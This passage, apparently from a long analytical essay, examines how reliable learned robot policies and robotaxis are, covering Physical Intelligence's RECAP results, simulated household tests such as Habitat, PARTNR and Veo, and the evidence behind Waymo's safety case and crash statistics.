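Varied laundry was the only task on which success stayed below the 90% range. Most box assembly failures occurred because the robot ran out of time.

The robot's own attempts contributed to the improvement. When the researchers trained only on demonstrations and corrections, the policy did worse on T-shirts and shorts. PPO, the algorithm behind Gigaflow, performed much worse than RECAP when trained on the same data. PPO normally collects fresh experience every few updates, which is easy in a simulator but impractical on a physical robot.

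On its web page, Physical Intelligence says the success rate for espresso also more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate that only halved. If failures fell from 18% to 9%, success rose from 82% to 91%.

Another test focused on one frequent error. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers present this as learning from autonomous attempts alone, but an appendix to Amin and colleagues' 2025 version lists 658 correction episodes for the same test. It is therefore unclear how much the robot achieved without human help.

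The paper also describes long continuous runs. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, although the company's web page gives 18 hours (5:30 am to 11:30 pm). It also folded laundry for more than two hours in a home that was new to it and assembled boxes in a chocolate-packing factory. These runs show that the hardware and software can operate for long periods, but neither the paper nor the web page gives the number of failed drinks. The web page lists 50 items of laundry, and even if the robot folded them all correctly, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 6%.

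### What a success rate means in daily use

A robot that does 100 tasks a day with a 95% success rate fails about five times a day. The chance of a day without a failure is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so its owner could expect about two such days a year.

Suppose a café will accept one failed drink a month. At 100 drinks a day, that is one in 3,000, or a success rate of 99.97%. A robot that starts at 95% has to halve its failure rate a little more than seven times to reach that target. Each halving is likely to be harder than the last because the robot has fewer failures to learn from. A robot that fails once in 20 attempts will fail about 30 times in 600, but one that fails once in 3,000 will usually not fail at all. Showing that the robot had reached the target would take about 9,000 drinks in a row without a failure, or three months of work with an unchanged policy.

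Higher throughput can also cancel much of the benefit of a lower failure rate. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts an hour before practice and fails at 20% of them, which gives eight successes and two failures. After practice, it makes 18 attempts an hour and fails at 10%, which gives 16.2 successes and 1.8 failures. The robot now succeeds about twice as often per hour and its failure rate has halved, but anyone who cleans up after the failures has almost as much work each hour as before.

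### Successful attempts that are unsafe

Some of the success criteria cover damage. An espresso attempt fails if the robot drops the portafilter or spills the coffee, and raters inspect boxes for damage. But the reward has no term for how hard the arm presses on the counter or how close it comes to someone's hand. An attempt in which the arm brushes against someone can therefore count as a full success, and Amin and colleagues do not report a safe-success rate, which would separate such attempts from safe ones.

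The reward also favours speed, because it subtracts a point for every step. Some of the time saved probably comes from less fumbling, which is harmless. But where the arm moves faster, a collision is more serious, because an arm moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy.

A further risk, which the experiments did not examine, is that with only two labels, a frequent small gain can outweigh a rare serious harm. Suppose a robot can carry a cup with a slow swing or a fast one, and past attempts contain equal numbers of each. The slow swing never drops the cup but is labeled positive only 30% of the time, because it often loses time. The fast swing is labeled positive 99% of the time and drops the cup the other 1%. Fast swings therefore make up 0.99/(0.99 + 0.30), or 77%, of the positive examples, so practice makes them more common. A penalty ten times as large for dropping the cup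 would not help much, because those attempts are already labeled negative and the label cannot become more negative.

The same movement can be safe in one situation and harmful in another, which *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls the action-consequence gap. A gripper closed far enough to hold a china cup firmly may crush a paper cup full of hot coffee. Limits on force and speed that act outside the learned policy, as in runtime assurance, would help because they do not depend on what the robot experienced during practice.

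Practice also requires failures. This is acceptable when the result is a badly folded shirt, but not when a car could hit a pedestrian. For the most dangerous mistakes, developers still need simulation, recorded near misses or a person who intervenes in time.

### Later models and other laboratories

Physical Intelligence trained π∗0.6 separately for each task. In *π0.7* (2026), the company claims that its successor, a single general model, performs as well as specialists fine-tuned for individual tasks. According to the Brazilian news report *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (Exame, 2026), the robot succeeded at a task with an air fryer 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when people guided it through the steps, so a success rate for such a robot means little without the instructions that people used.

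*FIERCE* (2026), a related method, turns a general policy into a fast, specialized one, using a reward for progress and a penalty for predicted failure. It averaged 92% success on two real tasks, against 85% without the penalty. The runs used a single random seed, and the paper does not fully document the number of tests, so the difference could be partly chance.

Success rates in unfamiliar places are much lower. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results from the Californian company Figure, whose humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The tasks and robots differ from those of π∗0.6, so these results cannot be used to rank the two companies. But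 Amin and colleagues tested each policy in the setting where it had practised, so their success rates do not show how well it would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

In accounts published by Physical Intelligence (2026), two partners describe using π0.6, the version trained by imitation without RECAP, in their commercial work. Ultra, which packs online orders, reports a full warehouse shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Weave, which folds laundry, halved interventions per load by adding its own data to the model's earlier training. At both companies, remote staff step in when the robot gets stuck, so customers receive a more dependable service than the policy could provide alone.

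Developers or their business partners ran all the tests behind these results, so none of the evaluations was independent. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises*, a French news report on π0.7, notes that each team uses its own test conditions and success criteria, and that there is no common method for checking the claims.

### Freezing the policy or letting it keep learning

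In RECAP, the robot collects a batch of attempts with a fixed policy, then Amin and colleagues retrain the policy and put the new version on the robot. They start each round of retraining from the general pre-trained model because they found that this prevents the policy from drifting over several rounds. They mention updating the model during data collection as an alternative they did not pursue.

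Continuous learning would let a robot adapt sooner to a new kind of fabric or a worn gripper, but it would leave little evidence of how reliable each version is. A robot that does 100 tasks a day and receives a new policy every week completes 700 tasks with each version. If all 700 succeed, the upper bound on that version's failure rate is about 0.4%. A robot that updates after every task completes only one with each version, so its developer would need a reason to believe that no single update can do much harm. Practice on real robots gives little support for that belief. In box assembly, for example, throughput fell after the first round before it rose in the second.

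*Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) describes a clearer failure. A specialist policy trained by reinforcement learning took over from a general model during the critical phase of a task, and together they succeeded every time. The researchers then fine-tuned the general model on ten of the specialist's successful runs so that it could do the whole task alone, but it succeeded in only 18 of 30 trials. It had copied the specialist's jittery movements along with the useful ones, and its own errors led it into situations that the ten runs did not cover. The new training data contained only successes, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

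Developers can estimate how much robot time retesting will take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 95% to 90%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 430 attempts with each version. At 200 seconds per attempt, that is 24 hours per version. Comparing the rates of rarer failures takes far longer, so developers also need targeted tests for the hazards they care most about and a way to return to the previous version.

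Test results for a frozen policy still go out of date, because the gripper wears and customers bring new clothes. Batch updates are a reasonable compromise, since the robot can gather experience every day while each version stays fixed long enough to test. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced a service for other companies in October, describes a cycle in which developers collect demonstrations, train the policy, test it on the robot, and use the failures to choose the next data. The final test needs cases the policy has not practiced on, unlike the 13 driving scenes that Cornelisse and colleagues used for both practice and testing.

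The service also makes it harder to tell when a robot has changed. The fine-tuned policy usually runs on remote computers, and the company says it can update the underlying models rapidly. A customer who moves to a newer model has to repeat the tests even if the robot, the task and the customer's own data are the same. Some early users also had trouble with their network connections, which more practice at folding shirts would not fix.

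## Household robots tested with simulated people and generated worlds

Testing each new version of a policy on real hardware takes hours of robot time, and developers can't responsibly run these tests around a toddler. They therefore also test household robots in simulated homes. Some build these homes from 3D models of rooms, objects and people, while others use a video model to generate what the robot's cameras would see. Both kinds of test are useful only if they predict how the robot would behave in a real home.

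### Simulated people in Habitat 3.0

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) presented a simulator from Meta in which a robot shares a furnished home with a simulated person. The simulator detects collisions using the person's skeleton of bones and rotating joints, while the skin only affects appearance. To walk, the person turns on the spot to face the next point on their path, then replays one recorded walking cycle until they arrive. To pick up an object, the person blends stored reaching poses, and the simulator attaches the object to the hand once the hand reaches it. These shortcuts, along with a fixed set of 12 body shapes, let one GPU produce over 1,000 frames a second.

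In the first of two tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to find a simulated person and follow 1–2 m behind. A policy trained by reinforcement learning found the person in 97% of episodes, but about half of all episodes ended in a collision with them. A hand-written controller with a map of the home collided just as often. The simulated person took the shortest path between random points and did not try to avoid the robot.

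In the second task, the robot and the person moved two objects to new places. As in self-play driving, habits that worked with familiar partners failed with others. A policy trained with a single partner succeeded 98.5% of the time with that partner, but only 51% of the time with a group of ten partners, most of them new to it. A policy trained with three scripted partners succeeded 72% of the time with the same group.

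Puig and colleagues then had 30 people control the simulated person with a keyboard and mouse. Both policies succeeded in every episode, because people worked out what the robot was doing and got out of its way. With simulated partners, one policy had looked far less reliable than the other. People took an average of 1,253 steps alone, 937 with the single-partner policy and 1,015 with the other. The single-partner policy had also been faster in simulation, which Puig and colleagues take as a sign that simulation can rank policies. But the difference between 937 and 1,015 steps was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence.

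The robots also bumped into the participants' simulated bodies in 12–13% of episodes. Participants at a keyboard don't feel these collisions and have little reason to be careful, so the study cannot show how people would move around a real robot.

### People and language models in PARTNR

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark of 100,000 written household tasks, built using Habitat. Some tasks have steps that must happen in a certain order, such as removing the candles from a table before bringing the plates. Others include steps that only the person can do, such as washing dishes. A language model drafted most of the tasks, along with the programs that check whether the robot and the person have completed them.

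Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the actions of both the robot and the simulated person from a text description of the home. The pair completed 73% of tasks when the simulator gave the robot perfect skills and knowledge of the objects in view. This fell to 57% when neural networks carried out the movements, and to 30% when the robot also had to recognise objects from camera images. Human participants completed 93%. Of the 63-point gap between 93% and 30%, 43 points appeared only when the robot had to handle and perceive objects for itself.

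The researchers also recruited 129 people to do the tasks through a similar interface, alone, in pairs or with a robot that a language model controlled:

| Team | Success | Simulator steps | Robot's share of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | none |
| Two people, one controlling the robot | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| A person and Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| A person and a smaller, fine-tuned model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

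Adding a second person reduced the number of steps by 22%, but adding a robot run by the large model increased it by 40%, and one run by the small model increased it by 13%. The extra steps don't show up in the success rates because people corrected or worked around the robots' mistakes. The smaller model did better partly because it responded faster.

Newer language models plan these tasks better. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 1,000 PARTNR tasks. The best success rate was 83.6%, for DeepSeek V3.2, when each agent could see what the other was doing in the same room. The earlier 73% is the right comparison, because in both cases the simulator supplied perfect skills and perception and the partner was a language model. Asking the models to predict their partner's next action lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons. The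 robot also tended to finish its share first and leave the simulated person to complete the task alone.

*HINT-Plan* (2026) first infers what a simulated resident is trying to do, then plans for both the resident and the robot. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it succeeded in 69.7% of trials, compared with 35.5% when the same model planned directly. When it inferred both sets of goals correctly, it produced a valid joint plan in 99.6% of cases, so most of the remaining difficulty was in inferring the goals. That would probably be harder with real residents, because the simulated ones always cooperate and act consistently with their goals.

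### Generating the robot's camera images

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) replaces the hand-built home with a video model, Veo 2. The Waymo World Model takes the same approach for driving. Veo 2 normally turns a text prompt into a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The team fine-tuned it on robot recordings to generate the images that should follow from the current camera images and a sequence of future arm positions.

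This makes a closed loop possible. The policy receives the images and an instruction, and outputs the next second of movement. The video model generates what the robot's four cameras would see as its two arms move, and the policy uses those images to choose its next movement. The model generates all four views together as tiles of one picture, which helps keep them consistent.

The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 real trials over the whole study. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it showed a success. The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

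The team next tested unfamiliar situations. They used an image editor to add a small toy, a large toy, a coloured cloth or a new object for the robot to handle, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would do the least harm and new objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. This is weak evidence because there were so few conditions. With four unrelated points, for example, chance would produce a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead.

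The researchers can use the same method to look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, and kept those in which the danger depended on what the robot did. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand near the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The policy behaved the same way when the team recreated these scenes with props.

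These examples show that the simulator can find real faults. The study does not report how many of the simulator's warnings were false or how many hazards it missed.

### Ranking policies and predicting failure rates

A simulator can put policies in exactly the right order and still be wrong about how often each one fails. The Pearson correlation, which most of these studies report, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It is 1 whenever

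simulated success = *a* + *b* × real success,

for any *a* and any positive *b*. The following numbers are invented:

| Policy | Real failures per 1,000 tasks | Pessimistic simulator | Optimistic simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 500 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 400 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 350 | 25 |
| D | 10 | 310 | 5 |

Both simulators have a correlation of 1 with reality, so they rank the policies perfectly. Suppose a developer will accept 50 failures per 1,000 tasks. The pessimistic simulator would lead the developer to reject all four policies, including two that are good enough. The optimistic one would lead the developer to release policy B, which fails twice as often as the developer allows. The pessimistic simulator also understates the improvement from A to D, showing a 38% reduction in failures when the real reduction is twentyfold.

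Errors in generated video can make a robot's estimated success rate too low or too high. If an object vanishes halfway through a task, a success is counted as a failure. The baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) made the opposite mistake, generating video of the robot completing tasks after it had failed to grasp the object.

One simulator can also be too optimistic about weak policies and too pessimistic about strong ones. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between generated and real success over 12 combinations of policy and task. The fitted line, in percentages, is

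generated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.53.

A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19% in the simulator, while one that really succeeds 90% of the time would score about 84%. The second policy would therefore fail about 16 of every 100 tasks in the simulator, compared with 10 in reality.

Developers can correct for some of this with real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method, SureSim, that combines many simulated runs with a few pairs of simulated and real runs. A simple version of the idea is

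estimated real success = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 5,000 simulated runs. Its developers also test it from 50 starting positions both in simulation, where it succeeds in 58% of trials, and in reality, where it succeeds in 70%. They add the 12-point difference to the 60%, which gives an estimated real success rate of 72%. This correction is precise if the simulator usually predicts the outcome of individual trials. When it does not, the extra simulated runs are of little use. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that in SureSim's low-correlation test, the simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than real trials alone.

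The correction is still unreliable for rare failures. If a robot injures someone once in 1,000 tasks, 50 real trials have a 95% chance of including no injuries, and the correction then can't reflect how well the simulator predicts them.

### Comparisons by other researchers

The Veo team tested its own simulator on its own company's policies. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), which uses conventional 3D simulation, also tested its own simulator, but took the real results from a separate benchmark, RoboArena. Its simulated scores for picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of 752 trials on real robots. The results for opening and closing things also agreed, but with more uncertainty because there were fewer real trials. This is good evidence that simulation can rank policies on simple tasks.

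*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result on whether policies fail in generated worlds the same way they fail in reality. It compared seven video-based simulators with two conventional ones and with 400 real trials, in which a humanoid robot swept up trash and collected clothes. A policy may drop a cloth in reality but reach for the wrong object in the generated video. Both count as failures, so the success rates agree, but engineers who trust the video will try to fix the robot's planning when the fault is in its grip.

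The clearest figures come from comparisons with RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. The generated worlds' estimates of how often policies made planning and execution errors were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The researchers also moved, turned or resized objects until a previously successful policy began to fail. In 95.2% of these tests, the generated worlds understated how much the policy's success rate changed. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that a robot tolerates a displaced laundry basket. RoboTwin is itself a simulation, so these errors are measured against an imperfect reference.

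### Disturbing the robot during a task

In most of these tests, no one interferes with the robot while it does its task. The RoboTrust Gym tests how models respond when conditions change during a task. It is part of *Safactory* (2025), a platform from the Shanghai AI Laboratory whose report is dated 2025 but covers models released in 2026. The gym uses Habitat to simulate household tasks with disturbances and uncertainty, and measures whether the model carries on steadily and safely. A companion environment tests whether models can follow instructions through several steps, such as finding an object and moving it.

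All the models scored low on both task completion and safety in the household tests. In the platform's desktop-computer tests, by contrast, some models completed more tasks by taking more risks, while others were safer but completed fewer.

The platform can also save a run at a risky decision and try different continuations from there, much as the search for ACAS X failures replayed random seeds. The report's examples involve deleted files and other computer errors, and it does not cover how well the method works for physical accidents.

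The household results are hard to turn into a claim about a real robot. *Safactory* does not list the disturbances or say how common they would be in a home. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of undisturbed tasks but in only 60% when someone moves the object it is about to pick up. If this happens in one task in five, its overall success rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%,

but if it happens in every second task, the rate is 75%. Separate scores for completion and safety also leave the safe-success rate open. A model that completes half its tasks and behaves safely in half could have a safe-success rate of anything from 0% to 50%.

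### What simulated homes leave out

Contact forces are the most obvious omission. Habitat attaches an object to the simulated person's hand, so the person can't drop it by gripping too weakly or crush it by gripping too hard. Veo generates images, which don't show how hard a gripper is squeezing a person's wrist. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that contact with small objects remains difficult, and show a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Better training data helps. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its video model on data from robots that had explored objects on their own, and its predicted success rates correlated with real ones at 0.88, although success rates don't measure force either.

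Soft objects cause similar trouble. PARTNR omits folding tasks, such as the laundry π∗0.6 practised on, because its simulator did not support them. Video models may eventually do better, since they can learn how moving cloth looks without anyone writing equations for it. However, the five Veo tasks were all pick-and-place, and the eight-second videos are too short to show a shirt being folded.

Habitat's simulated people can walk, reach and carry, but they cannot crawl under a table, grab the robot's arm or run after a ball, as a child or pet might. A dog may also move only at ankle height, where the robot's cameras capture little. A video model could generate a child in the scene, but the Veo simulator takes only the robot's movements as input, so the model's predictions would determine what the child did. The trials with props did not test whether such predictions match the behavior of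 real children.

People also change as they get used to a robot. Participants in the Habitat study completed ten episodes with each policy, too few to reveal habits that form over weeks. Suppose a robot fails to notice a person in a doorway once in 100 encounters, and a collision happens only if the person isn't looking either. In the first week, the resident is wary and looks away in 5% of encounters, so the chance of a collision is 1 in 2,000. Two months later, the resident trusts the robot and looks away half the time, which raises the chance to 1 in 200. With 20 encounters a day, the average time between collisions falls from 100 days to ten, although the robot's software and error rate haven't changed.

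## Waymo's simulation, safety argument and crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, can check its simulator against much more real-world experience than developers of household robots, who have little from real homes. On its safety data page, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about nine-tenths of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of the evidence for releasing each new version comes from simulation, and the road record shows how the released versions have performed.

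### Simulated road users that react

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes two kinds of simulated deployment. One replays recorded drives on a large scale. The other, counterfactual simulation, starts from a moment when a test driver took over from the software and models what would have happened if the software had kept control.

Since recorded road users cannot respond to a car that behaves differently, counterfactual simulation needs simulated ones that can.

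In 2023 Waymo opened a public competition to design simulated road users. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, so traffic in which everybody drives perfectly would be unrealistic. According to *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), the paper on the first winning entry, entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and must continue it for eight seconds, moving up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians every tenth of a second. They do this 32 times for each scene, because the same beginning can lead to different outcomes.

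*UniMM* (2025) lists nine measures that make up the score. Four are speed and acceleration, both along the path and in turning. Three concern other road users: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions. The last two are distance to the road edge and departures from the road.

According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the evaluator builds histograms from the simulated runs and uses them to estimate how likely the recorded behaviour is. In a simplified example, if a recorded car was travelling at 8 m/s at some moment and 16 of its 32 simulated versions were travelling at about that speed, the likelihood is 0.5. The realism score is a weighted combination of the measures.

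A simulator that moves every agent at constant velocity scores 0.3985 on the 2025 leaderboard, and the model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) scores 0.7145. But a higher score does not necessarily mean safer or more competent driving. When Cornelisse and colleagues ran the evaluation on their own policies, plain self-play scored 0.68 and self-play with some human data scored 0.725. The imitation system trained on 52 days of driving scored highest, at 0.755, although it collided more often than the self-play policies that used human data.

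The score is also a poor measure of how well a simulator reproduces rare mistakes. If a recorded driver does something dangerous in only one of 10,000 scenes, a simulator that never produces such behaviour loses at most 0.0001 from its average score. Yet those mistakes matter most for estimating a crash rate. The evaluator also scores only selected road users, mainly those with long enough recordings. The published scores are for research teams' models, so they do not show how realistic the road users in Waymo's own simulator are.

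### Generating what the sensors would see

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, generates camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses) as well as traffic. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Further training enabled the Waymo model to produce lidar data in the same form as Waymo's sensors.

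Engineers can change a simulated scene by sending the car along a different route from the one it took in a recording, rearranging the road and other road users, or altering the weather and time of day with a written instruction. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant, all of which its fleet has rarely or never encountered.

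Engineers can use generated sensor data to test perception and planning together, with the car's choices affecting what it detects next. This addresses a weakness of Gigaflow, whose policy received a ready-made list of nearby objects.

The announcement offers videos and describes the simulation as hyper-realistic, but gives no measure of how well results in the World Model predict behaviour on the road. The Veo study of robot arms compared simulated success rates with real trials. Appearance alone is an especially weak guide to the accuracy of simulated lidar data. Still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor like a mirror, so a real lidar may receive little signal from a flooded street. If the generated data showed a clear water surface, the simulated car might stop at a flood that the real one would enter.

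Elephant encounters are too rare for anyone to check a simulated one against many real ones. For more common events, Waymo could predict how often a new software version will brake hard when another car cuts in, then compare the prediction with the actual rate over the fleet's next few million miles.

### Twelve criteria for release

Waymo's standard for release is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from industry and regulatory standards. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that the company applies to each candidate version:

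| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
| --- | --- |
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, incomplete specifications and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the harm that could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangers that other road users create, compared with a model of human behaviour |
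| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and violation rates for traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
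| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each judged by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Missing or inadequate requirements, with deadlines for dealing with them |
| Field safety | New dangers in service, which may lead Waymo to suspend part or all of it |

Simulation matters most for the predicted collision risk. Waymo combines data on collisions and near-collisions from testing and past service with counterfactual simulations to estimate how often the new version would crash. It then compares this estimate with those for earlier versions to see whether anything has got worse.

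Each method's owner writes a report on the candidate. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can limit the risk by capping the fleet's mileage, dividing the miles among cities, releasing the software gradually or excluding conditions such as dense fog. No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues describe the overall judgement as qualitative and say that a single failing indicator seldom decides it, although single events have blocked releases in the past.

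In a separate safety case, Waymo explains why following this procedure should result in acceptable risk, and looks for weaknesses in the procedure. The team that writes the safety case is independent of the people who run the tests, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but they all work at Waymo. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) had already presented the general approach, which covers the car's hardware and software architecture, driving behaviour and operation in service.

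The 2025 paper does not give numerical targets, so readers can learn what Waymo measures but not what result would have stopped a release. This limits how far the argument can be trusted, because outsiders cannot examine the step from evidence to decision. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use. In its own summary of the criteria, Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to establish readiness.

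In collision avoidance testing, a scenario counts for the system if the system does better than the human model, and against it if the system does worse. A group of 200 scenarios with 40 better results and 10 worse ones would have a positive balance. Whether that is good enough depends on the target score and on whether the 10 worse results share a cause, such as late detection of small children. The separate reviews of vulnerable road users and severe crashes should catch such a pattern, but they also rely partly on judgement.

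### The attentive human and the Santa Monica collision

Waymo's model of a human driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who is watching the danger develop, so it is harder to beat than an average driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the tests, which cover urgent situations that someone else creates. Waymo used them before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix.

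This model became part of a public argument after a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off in January 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The child had run into the road from behind a tall SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model estimates a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference would be important if the estimate is right.

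The comparison concerns what happened after the child appeared. In the company's fuller statement, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the car detected the child immediately. A driver's speed before that moment matters too. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d* slows from *v₀* to *v* according to

*v₀*² − *v*² = 2*ad*.

For the Waymo car, 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at √253, or about 16 mph. Driving about 1 mph slower might therefore have prevented the contact. If the modelled human also approached at 17 mph, the same calculation gives 17² − 14² = 93, and √93 is just under 10 mph. An attentive person who had already slowed to that speed would have stopped short of the child, despite reacting later than the Waymo car. These calculations leave out the child's movement.

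NHTSA says that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, which are reasons to slow down in advance. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, opened investigations. Waymo's 14 mph estimate doesn't show whether 17 mph was a suitable speed for that street at that time, because a car that reacts faster than any person may still need improvement in predicting where a child might appear.

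### Observed and expected crashes

Waymo's data page compares the fleet's crashes with the number expected if people had driven the same distance in the same places. The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes to include unreported ones, which it estimates are about 32% of all injury crashes.

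The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and treat the expected number as exact.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
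| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |

The first row shows how the comparison works. People in these areas have about 0.214 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, and

0.214 × 271.3 ≈ 58.

Waymo had three such crashes, about 5% of the 58 expected. Because three is a small count, the true average over that distance could plausibly be as low as 0.6 or as high as 8.8, which gives the interval of 85% to 99% for the reduction. If the true average were 58, three or fewer crashes would almost never occur by chance.

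Errors in the counts are a more realistic worry. Waymo uses the police report to classify an injury as serious, and lists the case as unknown until it gets the report. Three more serious-injury crashes would reduce the improvement from 95% to 90%. If people in fact reported every injury crash to the police, the expected number of those crashes would fall to about 696 and the improvement for them to 74%.

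Some of the city figures are weaker evidence than they look. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

### An independent count

The strongest independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger studied 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even crashes too minor for anyone to report to the police, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable.

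Sixty-four driverless Waymo crashes met this standard, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas (rate ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent (ratio 0.19, interval 0.11 to 0.32). Waymo cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They had three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether their rate was higher or lower than that of human drivers.

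The overall reduction in injury crashes is close to the 82% on Waymo's page, but the two sources use different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's page gives 6.71. The IIHS figure covers a wider urban area and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo's gives more weight to the busier streets where its cars mostly drive. The reduction for the city is 76% with the IIHS benchmark and 90% with Waymo's. When Teoh and colleagues counted all police-reportable crashes, it was only 35%. The two sources also count injuries in Waymo's crashes differently and cover different years. A claim that Waymo is "90% safer" therefore means little without the city, the outcome and the benchmark.

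Neither source can establish how the fleet compares with human drivers on deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. Its total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the 272 million miles without a death that the rule of three requires at the national death rate, but Teoh and colleagues' figures for human drivers, which exclude freeways, offer a closer comparison. They imply about six fatal crashes over the same distance on similar streets. A record of none or one would be good evidence that Waymo does better. But even if the fleet had fatal crashes at half the human rate, it would average three over that distance and have only about a 20% chance of recording none or one.

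### How far the record supports the argument

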